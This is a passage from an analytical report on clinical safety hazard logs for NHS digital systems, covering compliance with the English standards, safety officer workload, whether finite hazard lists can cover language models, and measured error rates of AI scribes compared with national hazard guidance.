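The wording of a hazard affects which causes a team finds. A team that writes "loss of N3 connection" will naturally ask how to restore the connection. If it instead writes "a patient receives a drug they are allergic to", it can work backwards to several possible causes, such as a failed connection, an allergy saved to the wrong patient's record, or an allergy that staff never recorded. White recommends starting where staff treat the patient and working back.

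White rewrote all 54 entries in this form, and one experienced clinical safety officer found the sequence of events easier to understand. This doesn't show that the approach uncovers more hazards, because White was rewriting existing entries.

### Systems without a documented log

Many systems in English hospitals have no safety documents on file at all. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital technology. The figure counts a product once for each organisation that uses it, because each has to assess its own use. Fewer organisations could report which safety documents they held:

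| Safety case reports held | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's and the organisation's own | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| The manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| The organisation's own only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly over 100 per cent because different organisations answered each question. Only about 22 per cent of deployments had a local safety case, which should list hazards arising from local settings and ways of working.

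The 70 per cent covers systems for which the organisation could not show any documents. A manufacturer may have written a hazard log that the hospital never requested or filed. One organisation said it did not ask for the manufacturer's documents when buying software, because suppliers should provide them anyway, and did not record whether they had. The share of systems with no hazard log anywhere is therefore probably below 70 per cent, but hospital staff cannot use a log that the hospital has never seen.

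The count of systems is also uncertain. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, each reported between 3 and 1,115 systems, and one organisation counted only its "five core" record systems. Oskrochi and colleagues think the true number is higher and compliance lower. Two of them, Grimes and Oskrochi, have a commercial interest in the field, as they refer to their "clinical and commercial work" in *The NHS's digital blind spot* (2025). The organisations reported their own figures and had little reason to make their compliance look worse.

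Many of the undocumented systems are old. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that software that has run for years without problems probably carries less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time. Errors in one version of a heart-risk calculator lasted seven years and affected at least 260,000 people, and a fault in the national breast screening system went undetected for nine years and affected 122,000 women. A long period without known problems is therefore weak evidence of safety. Still, a hazard log would not necessarily have revealed these faults, since a workshop might easily miss something that thousands of users had missed.

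Full compliance is possible. Thirteen organisations, the largest with 50 systems, reported both kinds of safety case for every system. But the researchers counted documents without judging their quality, and they acknowledge that some safety cases are barely adapted templates.

### Time for the work

In a follow-up, the same researchers looked at who does this work. Organisations had the equivalent of about one full-time clinical safety officer on average, according to a BMJ Group press release from August 2026. Trusts averaged 1.3, and integrated care boards, which plan local services, averaged 0.4. The release puts the total number of technologies slightly higher, at 14,848, probably because seven more organisations had replied by then.

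Even these staffing figures are probably too high, because most officers did the job alongside other duties. In 11 organisations it was part of a senior post such as chief nurse. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* also reports that dedicated posts were uncommon. Officers start with little training, typically 9 to 12 hours according to Oskrochi and colleagues.

By a rough calculation, a full-time officer has less than three working days a year for each system. The average trust in the original study had 107 systems, so with 1.3 officers, each full-time officer would be responsible for about 82. A working year has some 220 days. The HFMEA workshop at the warfarin clinic alone took about four working days of staff time, without counting preparation. Many small systems do not need a new analysis every year, but officers must also review updates, investigate incidents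 and assess new purchases. With so little time, they understandably borrow entries from other logs.

Some organisations could not list their systems. Thirty-seven claimed a legal exemption from answering the request, most often because of the time and cost involved. Many of them said the data were inaccessible or that they had no central register. Without a register, nobody can tell which hazard logs are missing.

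### The review of the standards

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 as part of its review of the two standards. Participants included manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and participants considered current enforcement inadequate. Many favoured stricter rules for high-risk systems and more flexibility elsewhere, which would let safety officers focus their limited time on the high-risk systems.

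According to NHS England, the groups also named gaps in what the standards cover, including AI, complex interactions between systems, and work that crosses organisational boundaries. The last two are also what a tight boundary tends to hide. Participants also wanted better monitoring after launch. This has become more important because many developers now release small changes continuously instead of delivering a finished system, so a log that was thorough at launch can soon be out of date.

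NHS England then ran the public consultation from June to September 2026. It has promised to publish a report on the responses, with its proposals for revising the standards. New rules could require better logs and fill some of the gaps in scope, but they will not give more time to a safety officer with 82 systems.

### How much could better practice achieve?

Having a log for every system would probably bring the largest gain. Suppose incidents are spread evenly across deployments, and each local log matches 62 per cent of the incidents in its own deployment, the average for the lists in the three hospital comparisons. With local safety cases for only 22 per cent of deployments, about 14 per cent of all incidents would match a local log. Improving those logs until they matched 80 per cent of incidents in their own deployments would raise the total to about 18 per cent, while extending logs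 of the present quality to every deployment would raise it to 62 per cent.

The real gain would be smaller, because large record systems probably cause more incidents than minor ones and are more likely to have a safety case already. The 62 per cent also comes from teams that took part in research on medicines and radiotherapy, and a hospital that copies a log in an afternoon would probably do worse. Still, missing logs seem to be a bigger problem in England than imperfect methods.

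Even with a structured method and professionals who knew the work, those research teams missed more than a third of incidents. In two of the studies, most of the unlisted incidents were missed doses or timing problems. The teams might have foreseen these with a few standard prompts or a look at past incidents, although it is easy to choose the right prompt once the answer is known.

No single prompt would have caught all the failures missing from the German radiotherapy department's list, because they were too varied. Better practice can therefore probably prevent many of the gaps caused by absent logs, copied entries and overlooked familiar failures, but far fewer of those caused by unexpected interactions. Nobody has measured how common either kind of gap is in health IT.

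Training and support may not be enough to prevent these omissions. The teams that Liberati and colleagues studied had both, and they discovered hazards that they had previously overlooked. But the number of hazards they listed ranged from 5 to 99, and none of the 13 safety cases made a clear and convincing argument that the pathway was safe.

Researchers could use existing records to test whether more thorough hazard logs match more of the incidents that follow. They could take dated logs from hospitals that use the same product and have independent reviewers rate how thorough each one is. In 2026, two researchers who co-wrote *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* published a tool for rating safety cases, which the reviewers might be able to use. The main obstacle is access to the records. Participants in Habli and colleagues' workshops asked for anonymised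 hazard logs to be made public, and Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' safety cases.

An experiment would give a firmer answer. Researchers could randomly assign several hospitals about to install the same system either to work as usual or to receive an experienced facilitator, protected staff time and a set of prompts about omissions and delays. They would save each hospital's log as it stood on launch day. A year later, they would pool the incidents from all the hospitals and compare each log with the pool, matching hazards to incidents by cause and without knowing which hospital wrote the log. If they compared each log only with its own hospital's incidents, a hospital with good safety habits might have a worse-looking log because it may report more incidents.

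Such a study would need roughly 150 incidents to reliably distinguish 60 per cent coverage from 75 per cent, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. It would need more if logs vary widely between hospitals. The three hospital comparisons had 93 incidents in total.

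## Can a finite list of hazards cover an open-ended model?

Better practice would fill many of the gaps left by missing or careless logs, but even a team with unlimited time could not list everything a language model might write. Whether a hazard log can still be complete depends partly on whether it lists outputs, causes or harms. An AI scribe can produce a practically endless variety of faulty notes, for endless reasons, but there may be only a few dozen ways a faulty note can hurt a patient.

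No one appears to have fully defended the view that a finite list of hazards can cover an open-ended model, though several authors make parts of the argument. More authors openly support the opposite view.

### Few harms, many causes

Suppose a scribe can only put a draft note in front of a clinician. It can hurt a patient only if someone relies on the note. A team can sort the possible problems with five questions. Is everything in the note true? Does it include everything important from the consultation? Is it in the right patient's record? Does it arrive in time? Can only the right people read it? These questions cover a vast number of faulty notes, including ones nobody has imagined, because a note with a false statement fails the first question even if nobody expected that kind of error.

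*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) makes a similar proposal for cars. Developers would argue that nearly every situation that matters for safety is either known or so similar to a known one that the right response follows from it. Errors in the remaining situations would then little affect safety. The proposal concerns the examples used to train and test a car's software, but the same reasoning applies to a list of harms.

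A log organised by harm also makes it easier to find controls that work against many causes. For example, the scribe's comparison of each dose with the patient's medication list can catch errors whose causes aren't in the log. Suppose 1,000 causes each produce one wrong dose a year. Removing 50 of those causes would prevent 50 errors a year, while a comparison that catches 80 per cent of wrong doses would prevent 800.

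*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) describes how flying remains safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong. Crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes, and they don't need to know why a forecast failed. Dobbe criticizes general-purpose AI, but his example supports the idea that an unreliable component can be part of a safe system.

Some evidence also suggests that structured methods can find hazards in an open-ended model. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a model that generates images from written descriptions. They limited the analysis to its use by professional artists, and gathered information from 15 artists and 8 people who develop or evaluate such models. They used both methods to examine the preparation of the training data, the combination of the model with filters, and the artists'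 own work. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

The FMEA of the training data produced 22 failure modes. Some were well known, such as a filter that lets sexual images through, but others seemed to be new. For example, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove recent English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished model might serve artists from those groups poorly. The researchers found this problem by examining the steps of the process, without detailed knowledge of the model.

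Rismani and colleagues describe their lists as illustrative, not comprehensive, and did not compare them with later failures. Mylius (2025) makes similarly modest claims in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. He found that STPA could identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and he suggests using it to complement or check existing safety measures. Both studies suggest that a structured search is worth doing, but neither measures how many hazards it misses.

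### When nobody has fixed the use

The five questions work only because the scribe does only one task. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general-purpose models have so many applications, and therefore so many risks, that nobody can assess them as a whole. She compares them with aircraft, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and no certificate covers vehicles in general. In her view, anyone who wants to use a general-purpose model in several fields has to assess the risks of each use separately.

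Practitioners have the same doubt. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees liked the structure of FMEA and STPA but questioned how either would work for a model with no defined application or with many. One researcher said that a large model's functions are very hard to separate because the boundaries between them have disappeared. This is a problem for FMEA, which begins with a list of functions.

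Published risk lists for general-purpose AI tend to be selective for this reason. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six risks, chosen because they are commonly discussed, and traces one possible pathway to harm for each. It describes both the risks and the pathways as incomplete.

Dobbe goes further than Khlaaf and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. He regards safety as a property of a whole system, including its users, procedures and surroundings, so calling a model safe on its own is meaningless. He also cites what safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the limits that physical materials impose on other engineering, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should or shouldn't do.

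Khlaaf and Dobbe are right that no list can be complete for a model that people may use for anything. But Khlaaf's remedy, a separate assessment for each use, is close to what the English standards already require of hospitals. Her argument therefore rules out a complete log for the model behind a scribe, but not necessarily for the scribe itself. The scribe's log could still be incomplete because its real use may be wider than its stated one, as it was for the cardiology patient whose draft note recommended chemotherapy.

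### Harm without a malfunction

A hazard list built from what a system is supposed to do will miss harms that occur when the system works as intended. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that has to move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement by cutting in front of someone, so it needs a separate safety requirement. In her example, this forbids a lane change that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

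*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how a vehicle may stop in the road when it meets a situation it cannot handle, because stopping lowers the risk of a crash. A hazard log concerned only with collisions would have listed stopping as a control, but a stopped vehicle can also block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, though none definitely led to an injury.

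The five questions about the scribe have the same weakness. A note can be true, complete, prompt, confidential and in the right record, but so long that the next doctor skims it and misses the allergy on page three of four. The team can add a sixth question about length, but it can't be sure that six are enough. The list seemed complete only because the team assumed it knew every requirement for a good note.

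A team is less likely to miss such harms if it starts from the patient's treatment and works backwards, as White recommends. The hazard "a prescriber does not know about an allergy" covers both the overlong note and the inaccurate one. This objection is therefore serious for logs that start from the specification, but less so for logs that start from harm.

### After the analysis

Even a list that was complete on launch day may not stay complete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) gives the example of IBM's Watson system for cancer care, which based its advice on guidelines and published studies. In 2018 a new drug proved highly effective against tumours with a certain mutation. American regulators approved it on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their guidelines for that disease. Four cases were not enough to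 change Watson's recommendations, so its advice was now out of date even though the software had not changed.

Some people who work with the existing rules think those rules are poorly suited to this kind of change. Hughes (2025), England's patient safety commissioner, writes in *We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe* that medical device regulation assumes stable products with defined uses. The pharmacist Yvette Khozam similarly describes DCB0129 and DCB0160 as built for "predictable, fixed-logic software" in an article summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025). The criticism is fair for a log that a team writes once and files, but both standards also require monitoring after launch, which can deal with change if someone notices it.

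Changes in the people who use a system are particularly hard to notice. Raji and Dobbe describe the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, when the operator was looking at a phone. Uber could check recordings to see whether its operators were paying attention, but its managers rarely did. A hazard log could have listed operator inattention as a hazard and these checks as the control, and both entries would have been correct on paper.

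The clinician's review of a scribe's note could weaken in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people may trust wrong answers because a model presents them fluently and confidently. Suppose clinicians catch 90 per cent of a scribe's errors in the first month but only 60 per cent a year later. Even if the scribe makes errors at the same rate, clinicians now miss 400 of every 1,000 instead of 100, and the log still lists the same control.

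### Likelihood without a stable basis

A hazard log also needs a likelihood for each entry. Khlaaf considers estimating this an open problem for AI because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so they cannot work out its failure rate from its design. One practitioner in the interview study said nobody could tell whether some risks were 10 or 90 per cent likely. Khlaaf's sample entry, for a language model whose output favours some groups over others, gives a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a hundredfold range.

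Uncertainty about likelihood can change what a team has to do. In the English matrix, a hazard of major severity scores 2 if its likelihood is very low and 5 if it is very high, so the same hazard could be acceptable or stop the product's launch. Sampling can narrow the range of likelihoods, but only for the version and setting sampled.

Uncertainty about likelihood is a weaker argument against completeness than the others, because a team can list a hazard without knowing how likely it is. But the uncertainty affects which hazards the team deals with first, and a dangerous one near the bottom of a long list may get no more attention than one that is missing.

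### Coverage against usefulness

A team can always make its list more complete by making the entries vaguer. Here are three ways to describe a scribe's errors:

| Entry | What it would match | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect output" | Every error in a note | Nothing beyond reading the note |
| "The note omits a stated allergy" | Every missing allergy, whatever the cause | Test the scribe on consultations that mention allergies; have the clinician confirm allergies before approving the note |
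| Every possible wrong sentence, listed separately | One exact wording per entry | Block that wording |

The first entry covers every wrong note, but it doesn't help a tester decide what to try or a designer decide what to change.

Nobody could write the third list. Suppose a sentence has 15 words and there are only ten plausible choices for each. That gives 10¹⁵ sentences, which would take about 32 million years to read at one per second. If only one in a million were both believable and wrong, the list would still have a billion entries. It would also be of little use, because a filter that blocks one wrong sentence will miss the same mistake in slightly different words.

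The middle entry is useful because it leads to a test. A practice could record 100 acted consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy, then count the notes that leave it out. This works even if nobody knows why the scribe omits allergies. But the entry is too narrow to cover a note that records an allergy the patient doesn't have, which could deprive them of the best antibiotic.

A team can cover more hazards at this level of detail with a grid. It might pair each of eight kinds of information, such as allergies, doses and test results, with each of four kinds of error: the scribe leaves the information out, gets it wrong, invents it or attaches it to the wrong person. This makes 32 entries, about as many as the lung radiotherapy team had, and the team can base a test on each.

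The grid will still miss some errors, especially those that depend on context. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. The car's training may have included plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but not this combination. A scribe can make a similar error when a patient says, "They told me I was allergic to penicillin, but the test was negative." A note that records the allergy and omits the test is misleading, even though it repeats only things the patient said.

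The team could add a last row for "any other error" to make the grid formally complete, but that row would be as vague as "incorrect output", and nobody could test for it. Anyone who calculates coverage should therefore separately count the incidents that match only such a row. If 100 incidents occur and 70 match one of the 32 specific entries, practical coverage is 70 per cent, even though the other 30 match the last row.

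### How the car industry handles unknown hazards

Carmakers have a standard written on the assumption that the list of hazards will be incomplete. ISO 21448, published by the international standards body ISO (2022), covers driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software fails to recognise what is in front of the car. ISO notes that this is particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

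ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developers know the situation, and the car handles it safely | The developers know that the car may behave dangerously |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the situation, but the car would handle it safely | Nobody has considered the situation, and the car would behave dangerously |

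The work is to shrink the two hazardous groups, known and unknown. As *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains, finding a hazardous situation moves it from unknown to known, and dealing with it moves it from hazardous to safe. For a scribe, a patient who mentions a relative's medicine is a known hazardous situation. No one can give an example of an unknown one, because writing it down would make it known.

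According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard's explicit treatment of situations that are both unknown and unsafe was new. Developers have to look for these situations, for example through long road tests and simulation, and then show that the remaining risk is low enough, but they do not have to list them all. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes this second step as proof by statistical testing. The developers set the threshold beforehand, as in ISO's example of a limit of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk but does not fix how many hazardous situations may remain or how often they may occur. The 2022 edition also added a clause on monitoring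 cars after their release.

Under ISO 21448, developers keep a list of known hazards and separately estimate the risk from everything else. An ordinary hazard log has no place for that estimate. A practice could add one for its AI scribe by using the methods for estimating unlisted failures and counting consultations instead of kilometres.

Critics doubt that developers can make the estimate low enough. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that developers cannot anticipate every rare case on an open road but must still determine how much those cases add to the risk. Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes developers can find enough of the dangerous situations before the first release. That may be impossible if the danger comes mostly from a huge number of very rare situations.

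Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Over a billion miles of testing, each car meets about 1,000 surprises. The first car has only 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. Testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles, so testers see only about 1 per cent of them. If they fix every one they see, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

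For the second car, listing and fixing causes is nearly pointless, and a control that works whatever the cause would achieve far more. If a general safeguard prevented harm in 90 per cent of surprises, harmful surprises would occur once every 10 million miles, even though the developers would still know only 1 per cent of the causes. This is a strong argument against relying on a list of causes, and a reason to organise the log by harm.

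Knowing about a hazard doesn't guarantee a fix either. In his more recent article, Koopman cites reports that a school district tried to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses, without success. He also argues that developers need to catch only enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from this, if they can get there at all.

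The standard has a narrower scope than a hazard log for a general-purpose model would need. It covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A car's job is always to drive, even if the roads are unpredictable. A general-purpose model has no such fixed job, so it is often unclear what would violate its intended use.

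### Limits on use and permissions

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different systems in mind. The argument that a list can be complete applies to a tool with one job, while the argument against it is strongest for a model that can do anything. Whether a finite list can cover a real product's hazards depends on how narrow the product's use is and what it can do without anyone's approval.

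Khlaaf proposes that developers describe a system's intended use as makers of self-driving cars describe the roads and weather their cars can handle. Her description covers the field of application, the people involved, how the system receives data and affects the world, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. For a scribe, it might specify English-speaking adults at routine appointments in general practice, with no access to the prescribing system. The team can then search for hazards within those limits. Rismani and colleagues warn in their study of the image generator that the hazards a team finds depend heavily on where it sets the limits.

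A description does not enforce a limit by itself. Koopman and Widen point out that a human driver normally decides when conditions are too bad to drive, whereas a driverless car has to recognise this itself, which is difficult for machine learning. The car may not detect a situation that its training did not cover. A scribe for English-speaking adults may likewise produce a fluent note from a consultation held partly in Polish. The practice needs a way to enforce the limit, such as a language check that switches the scribe off, and has to test whether it works.

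Limits on permissions are easier to enforce because they don't depend on the model recognising anything. If the scribe has no connection to the prescribing system, it cannot send a prescription, whatever it writes. Limiting permissions also greatly reduces the number of possibilities a team has to consider. If an AI agent in a hospital can take three kinds of action and carries out tasks in five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, and a team that spent ten minutes on each would finish in about 40 hours. With 20 kinds of action there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences, which would take one person about 300 working years. Most would be harmless or absurd, but the team would have to look at them to know that.

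Restrictions make these models less useful, since much of their appeal is that they can do many things. A doctor may want the free-text box that lets a scribe write a referral letter as well as a note, even though it also lets the scribe give unwanted advice. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe proposes replacing general-purpose models with simpler ones that engineers can analyse. That would make the hazard log easier to complete, but it would rule out most present-day scribes, which rely on a language model to summarise ordinary conversation.

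Removing permissions also helps less if people approve whatever the system suggests. A scribe that can only draft notes still influences prescriptions, referrals and diagnoses, because clinicians rely on its notes. If clinicians stop reading the drafts carefully, the scribe can in effect write to the record on its own. The team should therefore judge the scribe's permissions by how it works in daily use, not by its settings.

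A log organised by harm can be nearly complete for a scribe that only drafts notes, as long as the practice has defined and enforced the setting in which it is used and the clinicians' review works. The log will still miss many causes, and perhaps an occasional harm like that of the overlong note. An agent that can send messages, change records and run commands can cause almost any harm that a person could cause at the same computer, and a team can list only some of them. Letting a scribe send prescriptions would therefore require a larger revision of the log than replacing its language model would. A new model mostly adds causes of harms already listed, whereas the new permission would let a wrong dose reach a pharmacy before any clinician had seen it.

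## Were the failures of clinical language models in the hazard lists?

AI scribes have been in use long enough for researchers to count their errors, and British public bodies have published lists of what could go wrong with these tools. Comparing the errors with the lists shows how well people can foresee the failures of a language model with one fairly narrow job. The comparison is rough because the lists are national guidance, not the hazard logs of particular products.

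### What the lists contained, and when

In April 2025, NHS England issued its first guidance on scribes, which required organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the key risks and complete the documents that DCB0160 requires, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The current second version lists three clinical hazards: missing critical information, incorrect information or context, and delayed output. NHS England says these can arise when a product struggles with clinical terms, fast speech, accents or speech disorders, or records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. Other entries cover overreliance on the product, unintended functions, and staff use of scribes without their organisation's approval.

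NHS England's summary of changes in the second version does not mention these hazards, so they probably date from April 2025. The danger of a note ending up with the wrong patient seems to be a later addition, because it appears in a passage on connecting scribes to the record system that NHS England expanded in the second version.

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop in February 2025 on content invented by AI. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* lists six consequences of such content, including misled clinicians, false information in medical records and a false sense of security. Participants also discussed "function creep", in which a product begins to do things outside its intended purpose. Google researchers had already argued in *Safety principles for medical summarization using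 generative AI* (Obika, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) that models which summarise medical text could bring new hazards, and that developers should add new methods to the existing safety standards.

A manufacturer's hazard log would allow a stricter test, but no complete log for a scribe appears to be public. Suppliers provide safety evidence to a registry that NHS organisations can consult. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises example hazard logs during 2026 and 2027.

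Some of the errors may match the guidance because they were already known, rather than because anyone foresaw them. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counted invented and omitted content in model-written notes, and its first version appeared online in September 2024. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reported scribe errors three months before the guidance came out. An American pilot from the summer of 2024 is a better test of foresight, because its results appeared a year after the guidance.

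### How often the drafts were wrong

In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes in two months. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' ratings of 356 of their own drafts for four kinds of error. In 18 per cent, the scribe had left out something the physician would have included. In 11.5 per cent it had invented something, and in 9.3 per cent it had included a real remark by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. Four drafts had wording that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

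Most errors were mild or moderate, but in 19 drafts (5.3 per cent) the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error. This is a rough estimate because the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the 20 requested.

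A test on real British consultations found unsupported statements more often. The company Tortus AI describes it in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of reports that developers wrote about their own products. A language model compared drafts from the company's scribe, TORTUS, with the transcripts, picked out unsupported statements and judged whether any of them could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another decision. At least one such statement appeared in 39 per cent of drafts with the product's safeguards switched off and in 20 per cent with them on. The company ran the test in the background, so it did not change clinicians' notes.

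| Study | Drafts | Who looked for errors | Invented or unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, mostly from acted consultations | Two doctors, using the transcript | 1.47% of sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The treating physician, usually on the same day | 11.5% of drafts |
| TORTUS test in the MHRA report, safeguards off | 580 real consultations | A language model, using the transcript | 39% of drafts, counting only statements that could affect care |
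| The same test, safeguards on | 580 real consultations | A language model, using the transcript | 20% of drafts, counting only statements that could affect care |

These rates differ partly because the studies count different things. The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47 per cent of sentences are invented and they fall at random, about 35 per cent of notes will contain at least one invented sentence (1 − 0.9853²⁹). The same drafts could therefore look very safe or rather unsafe, depending on whether a study counts sentences or notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries whose reported rates of invention ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Only one of the 30 studies analysed how errors might harm patients.

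The method of checking also affects the result. Physicians at Davis typically rated a draft from memory about four hours after the visit, so they probably missed some errors. The model that judged the TORTUS drafts had the full transcript, but it could not detect speech recognition errors because the transcript contained them too. The TORTUS percentages also exclude omissions. In the company's separate test on acted consultations, most of the problems that remained with the safeguards on did not concern diagnoses or prescriptions. For example, one draft recorded advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, although nobody had given it.

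Other studies also found errors but did not establish how common they are. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them. Clinicians who audited their own notes for *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found invented or omitted information only infrequently. None of the three studies in the table followed patients to see whether errors that clinicians missed in their review had harmed anyone.

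### Putting measured errors into a hazard matrix

Asgari and colleagues counted errors and also rated each major one for severity and likelihood, using the same categories as the English standards. They counted an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. For most of the work, they ran a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 25 acted general practice consultations at a time. They changed the instructions or the processing steps in each of 18 experiments. Fifty doctors took part, and two of them checked each note against its transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, so they had a commercial interest in the results.

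| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The paper emphasises that inventions are more dangerous than omissions, because 44 per cent of inventions were major compared with 17 per cent of omissions. This is true of individual errors, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions overall. The omission rate also looks low because it is a share of every sentence in the conversation, including greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note.

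At Davis, physicians found nine invented statements and seven omissions that could cause serious harm, so omissions were not the majority there. This may be because a physician reading a draft can see false statements but has to rely on memory to notice omissions, whereas Asgari and colleagues had reviewers go through the transcript sentence by sentence.

The 1.47 per cent is an average over good and bad set-ups, not the error rate of any product. In one experiment, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, which they expected to make it more precise. Compared with an experiment without that step, major inventions rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The experiment with the extra step produced 54 of the 191 inventions. Better instructions reduced both kinds of error, with one revision cutting major inventions from 4 to 1 and major omissions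 from 24 to 10.

For the matrix, the researchers turned these counts into likelihoods. They rated an error's likelihood as very low if it affected fewer than 1 per cent of notes, medium if it affected 10 to 60 per cent, and very high if it affected more than 90 per cent. This improves on the guesswork that Habli and colleagues found in English hazard logs, because anyone can repeat the count after the product changes.

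The method has three weaknesses. An experiment with 25 notes cannot establish a rate below 1 per cent, since one affected note is already 4 per cent. The best set-up had no major omissions in 25 notes, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. The researchers had also improved the instructions by testing them repeatedly on the same kind of consultation. Finally, the counts give the chance of an error, whereas likelihood in the English standards means the chance of harm.

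The matrix can give the same score before and after a change that makes a system safer. The revision cut the number of major inventions from 4 to 1. If each one affected a different note, the share of affected notes would fall from 16 to 4 per cent, and the likelihood from medium to low. The score would stay at 3, as with the wrong-dose entry for the invented scribe, so a team that looked only at the score would see no benefit from the revision.

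### How well the lists matched

The next table compares the main failures with the hazards that NHS England and the MHRA workshop listed. No study has made this comparison, so the ratings are the author's own.

| Observed failure | Match by harm | Match by cause | Match by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note omits an important point | Yes | Partly: the lists mention unclear speech, but not a model that drops a point when summarising | Partly: the clinician has to remember the point |
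| The note contains an invented statement | Yes | Partly: the lists explain only why models in general invent things | Yes: clinician review |
| The note gives the patient a relative's medicine | Yes | Partly: the lists mention wrongly labelled speakers, but not confusion about whom a remark concerns | Yes: clinician review |
| The scribe mishears a drug's name | Yes | Yes: difficult clinical terms | Yes: clinician review |
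| The note contains treatment advice that nobody asked for | Yes | Yes: functions that nobody intended | Yes: restricted output formats and clinician review |
| The note records a warning that the patient never received | Only as inaccurate documentation | Partly: the lists explain only why models in general invent things | Partly: the clinician may assume they gave the warning |
| A step meant to improve accuracy multiplies errors | Yes | No | Partly: audits can reveal the increase |

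All seven failures match entries in the hazard lists by harm, at least loosely, but only two clearly match by cause. This fits the argument that a scribe can hurt patients in only a few ways but for many reasons. This comparison is also a much easier test than the hospital comparisons, because an entry such as "incorrect information" covers nearly everything that a note can get wrong.

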